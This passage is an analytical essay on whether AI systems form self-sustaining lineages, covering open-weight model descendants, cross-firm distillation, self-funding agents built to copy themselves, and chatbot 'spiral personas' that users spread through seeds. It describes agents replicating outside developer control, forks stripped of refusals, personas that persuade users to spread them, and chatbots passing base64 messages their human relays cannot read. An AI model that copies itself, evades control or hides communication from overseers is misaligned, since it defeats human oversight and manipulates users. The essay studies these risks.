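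Miller and Drexler's idea of testers who pose as ordinary customers would suit this market well, because a tester can send an agent the same request thousands of times and change one detail at a time. For example, a tester could give ten agents the same shopping list, have the seller of the best product reply last with a description in plain human prose, and publish how often each agent still bought that product.

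## Open models and self-funding agents: copying outside the developer's control

OpenAI could retire GPT-4o because it held the only copies. Users could protest or cancel their subscriptions, but they could not run the model themselves. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, alter them and publish the result, and neither the developer nor a government can recall the copies afterwards. This removes one of the main controls on which models persist, although someone still has to want a copy for one to be made.

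### Family trees on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents attacked in July 2026, runs the largest public collection of such models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces which of 1.86 million models there descended from which, using tags in which uploaders name the model they started from. Most derived models are made in one of three ways. *Fine-tuning* continues a model's training on new data. *Quantization* stores the parameters less precisely, so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. An *adapter* is a small set of extra parameters added to the original. People also merge models, though much less often.

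IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 recorded descendants. Of its 18 direct offspring, 13 were quantized versions and five were fine-tuned. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, had offspring of their own. In other families, some lines run to nearly 40 generations.

Laufer and colleagues compared related models using the text attached to each one. This text is a short record of details such as the licence, languages and task, often with a longer description called a model card. They did not examine the models' parameters, so their results concern what uploaders wrote about the models, not how the models behave.

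On Hugging Face, models from the same family had more in common than models picked at random, as one would expect if offspring inherit traits from their parents. But siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, which suggests that most changes went in a common direction. Random copying errors would not produce this pattern. If a model has ten traits, each with two possible forms and a one in ten chance of changing in any offspring, a child matches its parent on 90% of traits on average, while two siblings match on only 82%, because either may have changed. If instead nine traits never change and the tenth changes in 90% of offspring, a child matches its parent on 91% of traits on average, but siblings match on 98%.

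The licence changed between parent and offspring models in 15% of about 320,000 cases, mostly from restrictive commercial licences to more open ones. The licences can be ranked so that 84% of the changes go in the same direction. If the changes had been random, no ranking could have put much more than half of them in the same direction. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a modified model to pass on the licence too, but when a Gemma descendant's licence changed, the new one usually lacked that condition. Offspring also tended to list fewer languages than their parents, often only English, and their model cards were about half as long.

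Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressures from the market and from developers' habits produced these trends. Software may account for some of the resemblance between siblings. About 30% of descendants had model cards containing "automatically generated" or "generated automatically", so two siblings could look alike because their makers used the same tool. A record that lists only English also doesn't prove that the model has lost the ability to handle French.

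Even real changes in a common direction would not be evidence of selection. If everyone who adapts a model adds English data, all its offspring move towards English, whether or not that leads to more descendants. The study traced changes from parent to offspring but did not test which traits led to more offspring.

People still select the models, some choosing which to use and others which to build on. The most downloaded model detects sexually explicit images, presumably for websites that want to remove them, while the one most often built on is an image generator, FLUX.1-dev. A model that nobody likes can stay on the site indefinitely, but nobody builds new models from it.

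This supports Boudry's description of open models as breeding with more breeders. But more breeders make it harder to keep a trait that some of them dislike. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse to help with crimes, and 999 of the 1,000 people who adapt it keep the refusals. The other person can publish a version without the refusals, and anyone can download it. With a closed model, the developer would have to agree to the change.

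### Heredity between rivals

Distillation can also copy a trait from a model whose developer never released its parameters. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese documents, gives an example from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. In 2024, researchers there selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

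The resulting model inherited traits from two sources, Alibaba's parameters and OpenAI's answers. By choosing which answers to keep, the researchers could take the traits they wanted and leave the rest, which a dog breeder cannot do when crossing two dogs.

In September 2026 the US government accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. The NSA, CISA and FBI, in their joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), name DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the agencies, the firms have sent millions of requests to American models since at least late 2024, partly through resellers that help them evade regional restrictions. The agencies consider distillation the core of the firms' development strategy.

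According to the advisory, Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic had released Fable 5 only about three months before the advisory, and the model was suspended for almost three weeks of that time. If this is right, traits can pass between firms very quickly. Withdrawing a model stops new requests to it, but rivals can still train on the answers they have already saved.

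The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in early 2025 and GPT-5 in August, so GPT-5 could have contributed only to later versions.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless on 9 September. It described distillation as a common practice of "mutual learning" and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling many Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had also defended distillation as a standard technique, but said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft. The American agencies also accept that distillation is a legitimate technique in general. The two governments disagree mainly about permission and scale, which matter legally but don't affect whether traits pass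 from one model to another.

Sources also disagree about how much capability distillation passes on. An American official told Reuters that large-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. AsiaOne adds that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing. The documents show that the practice is widespread in China, but not how far behind Chinese models would be without it.

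Distillation also allows a trait to succeed even if the firm that developed it fails. The developer earns a fee for each answer but nothing from sales of a model trained on those answers. A way of solving programming problems could therefore spread through the whole industry while the firm that first trained a model to use it went bankrupt.

The agencies advise American firms to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. In evolutionary terms, this would make inheritance less faithful. Customers whom a firm suspected by mistake would also get worse answers, and might never find out.

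### Agents that pay their own bills

People pay for the copies in all of these cases. An agent could pay for its own copy if it earned enough to cover its running costs and had enough left over for another agent. According to CryptoRank, on 17 February 2026 the developer Sigil Wen announced an AI that he described as the first to fund, improve and copy itself without help. The AI's public documentation, Conway Research's *Automaton*, explains how it is meant to work.

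When someone starts an automaton, the program creates a cryptocurrency wallet and follows a "genesis prompt", an instruction written by its creator. It then repeatedly reasons, acts and checks the result. It can write software, register web addresses and rent computers. When money runs low, it switches to a cheaper model and drops less urgent tasks, and when the balance reaches zero, it stops. A successful automaton is supposed to rent a second computer, put money into a new wallet, write another genesis prompt and start its offspring.

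The offspring would inherit instructions and money, but it would have to rent its intelligence. The documentation lists Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 among the available models, and the companies that own them could refuse to serve it. (The list also includes Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, which other companies could supply.)

The available evidence suggests that the agents' money came mostly from people. The program has a command for its creator to add funds, and Wen wrote on the project's page that he had bought more servers for the agents. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), a summary of an interview two days after the announcement, reports that he was adding server credits $1,000 at a time, that the agents used them up within minutes, and that he had reached the limit on his personal credit cards. Wen claimed that thousands of agents were running, but he was deliberately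 vague about which ways of earning worked, arguing that successful traders don't advertise their methods either. That is a fair reason to keep methods secret, but he could have published the agents' total earnings without revealing how they made them.

The Breakdown's *Thursday links*, a cryptocurrency newsletter, reported that the wallet of Wen's agent held 42.17 USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar. The balance doesn't show whether the money came from a customer or from Wen. Neither the documentation nor the interview summary identifies a copy that an agent paid for out of its own income.

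Other projects provide little more evidence that agents can fund themselves. Build or die's *AI Agents as On-Chain Micro-Startups* (2026) reports that the eight highest-spending public agents on that platform had spent a total of $51.73 by April 2026, or about $6.50 each. They draw on a deposit and can add to it by selling services. EigenCloud's *From wallet to company* claims that agents already earn income and pay their own bills, but its example is Sovra, a cartoonist agent that EigenCloud itself built. Even if the claim is true, an agent that can pay for its own computer may not be able to pay for a second one to run a copy.

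Whether self-funding agents multiply or die out depends on how many copies each one pays for, on average, before it stops. Suppose each agent earns a surplus of 50 cents a day for 60 days, and starting a copy costs $50. Each agent accumulates $30, enough for 0.6 of a copy. A hundred agents would then produce 60 more, those would produce 36, and the line would eventually die out. If the surplus were a dollar a day, each agent would pay for 1.2 copies, and a hundred agents would become 619 after ten generations.

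Human money can make a population of agents look self-sustaining when it is not. If people start 100 new agents in every generation, and each agent pays for 0.6 of a copy on average, the population settles at 250. Most of those agents would have an agent as their parent, yet the population would die out once people stopped adding to it. Thousands of running automatons would therefore not be enough to show that they sustain themselves, even if some of them had reproduced.

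Wen expects natural selection to take over. He wrote that "the agents that find ways to earn will proliferate" and the others will die out. According to the newsletter, an agent could make its 42 dollars last more or less forever by running very rarely. It would survive but leave no copies, so selection for copying would not favour it, just as it would not favour Marshall's machines that lasted longer without reproducing more.

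If agents did multiply from their earnings, the kind of selection would depend on how they earned the money. An agent that sells software is subject to market selection even if it keeps the surplus, because its customers can leave. Wen also mentioned prediction markets, where people bet on events. An agent that wins money from other bettors has no customers who could leave, so this is closer to replicator selection, although agents that bet only against one another could not all make a profit.

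Automaton has a built-in "constitution" that forbids harm, fraud and spam and requires the agent to die rather than break the rule against harm. An agent can't edit these rules and must pass them on to its offspring, but people can edit them because anyone may copy and change the code. If an agent without the rules earned more, its descendants would multiply faster. Hendrycks gives a similar example of a company whose agent may break the law as long as nobody catches it.

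Wen argued that developing such agents in public, where others can watch them, was safer. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected that giving AI more autonomy without strong human alignment could increase systemic risk, according to EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate*. Public code makes faults easier to find but also makes the program easier to copy with its restrictions removed.

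### Personas that users copy

An agent needs money to rent a computer, but a chatbot's users already have access to one. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), by Adele Lopez, describes chatbot characters, or *personas*, that seemed to spread by getting users to post instructions for recreating them. Lopez had searched by hand through hundreds, possibly thousands, of accounts, mostly on the discussion site Reddit.

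In a typical case, a user of GPT-4o reported in April 2025 that the chatbot had "awakened". The persona claimed to be self-aware and wrote at length about spirals and recursion, so Lopez called it a *spiral persona*. Users posted their personas' manifestos online and often went on to start projects with them. Some published "seeds", prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chats. Others made "spores", collections of text that define one particular persona in enough detail to restore it later, even on another company's model.

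This would be replication through human hosts. A persona writes a seed, its user posts it, and a second user pastes it into a chat, where the model produces a similar persona. Only text is passed on, and users and chatbots can alter it along the way. The model's parameters don't change, and nobody copies them. A seed that makes its readers more eager to share it will become more common, whether or not any chatbot intends this. In one case, two chatbots exchanged messages in base64, which encodes text as characters that people can't easily read. Lopez presumed that the users relaying these messages no longer knew what they contained.

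Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and about half produced a persona of the right kind. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* estimates that about 30% of cases led to a project. If all these projects involved publishing a seed, and half the people who tried a seed got a lasting persona, about seven people would have to try each published seed for the number of personas to hold steady. The true figure is probably higher, because many projects took other forms and a persona that appears in one test may not last.

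The main difficulty is that similar personas need not have come from one another. Lopez found that GPT-4o produced spiral personas without a seed, and that some users were upset to discover that others had the same supposedly private insights. This suggests that many cases had a common cause in the model, as does their timing. Cases became common at the start of April, soon after an update to GPT-4o on 27 March, and declined noticeably in August, when OpenAI removed the model. If the seeds had been enough to sustain the personas, removing one model should have mattered less. However, new cases appeared after the removal, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days, so the decline does not settle whether the seeds or the model sustained the personas.

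The sample is also limited, because Lopez looked for unusual accounts and didn't know how many users saw a seed, ignored it or tried it without posting. A few trials on one model can't show selection, but someone could test for it by collecting dated seeds and checking whether later ones recreate personas more reliably or get more people to share them.

A commenter on the post objected to the comparison with parasites, arguing that users who believe a persona is sentient may be trying to help it. The commenter added that describing Christianity as a text that infects its readers would leave out that Christians believe it. Another commenter answered that the texts best at spreading will make such claims whether or not they are true. Lopez replied that something can be a parasite even if its host consents, and reserved the word for personas that harm their users. *Persona Parasitology*, a later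 post, examines what the comparison predicts.

The objection about belief is useful even in an account based on replicators, because users' beliefs and feelings determine which texts they share. Their choices resemble Darwin's unconscious selection of dogs, except that a persona's text can persuade users to value different things. Some users also published manifestos in the hope that developers would train future models on them, which would give the personas a second way to pass on their traits. Lopez advised developers to leave such material out of their training data. People still control that route as long as developers do so.

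### Conditions met and missing

Rana and Singh propose that regulators ask of any AI system, "Can this system become a lineage?" AI agents have copied themselves in tests, but to form a lineage, the copies must also keep running long enough to make further copies. That takes memory and processor time, which Ray gave to the programs in Tierra but which somebody has to pay for on the internet.

| Condition for sustained replicator selection | Open-weight models | Self-funding agents | Spiral personas |
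|---|---|---|---|
| Variation | Met | Met | Met |
| Heredity | Met | Designed, but no documented offspring | Partly met, through seeds and spores |
| Some variants leave more copies | Met | Not shown | Likely, but not measured |
| Copying without the developer's consent | Met | Met for the code, but not for rented commercial models | Met for the text, but it needs a model to run on |
| Copies obtain their own resources | Missing | Not shown | Missing; users and developers supply them |
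| Copying continues when people stop supporting it | Missing | Not shown | Missing |

Someone could run a self-funding agent on an open-weight model. The model's developer could not cut it off, though a company that rented it a computer still could. To show that such an agent sustained itself, researchers would need accounts that separate its earnings from the deposits and free credits people had given it. The accounts would also have to record that the agent's earnings paid for a copy, and that the copy's earnings paid for another.
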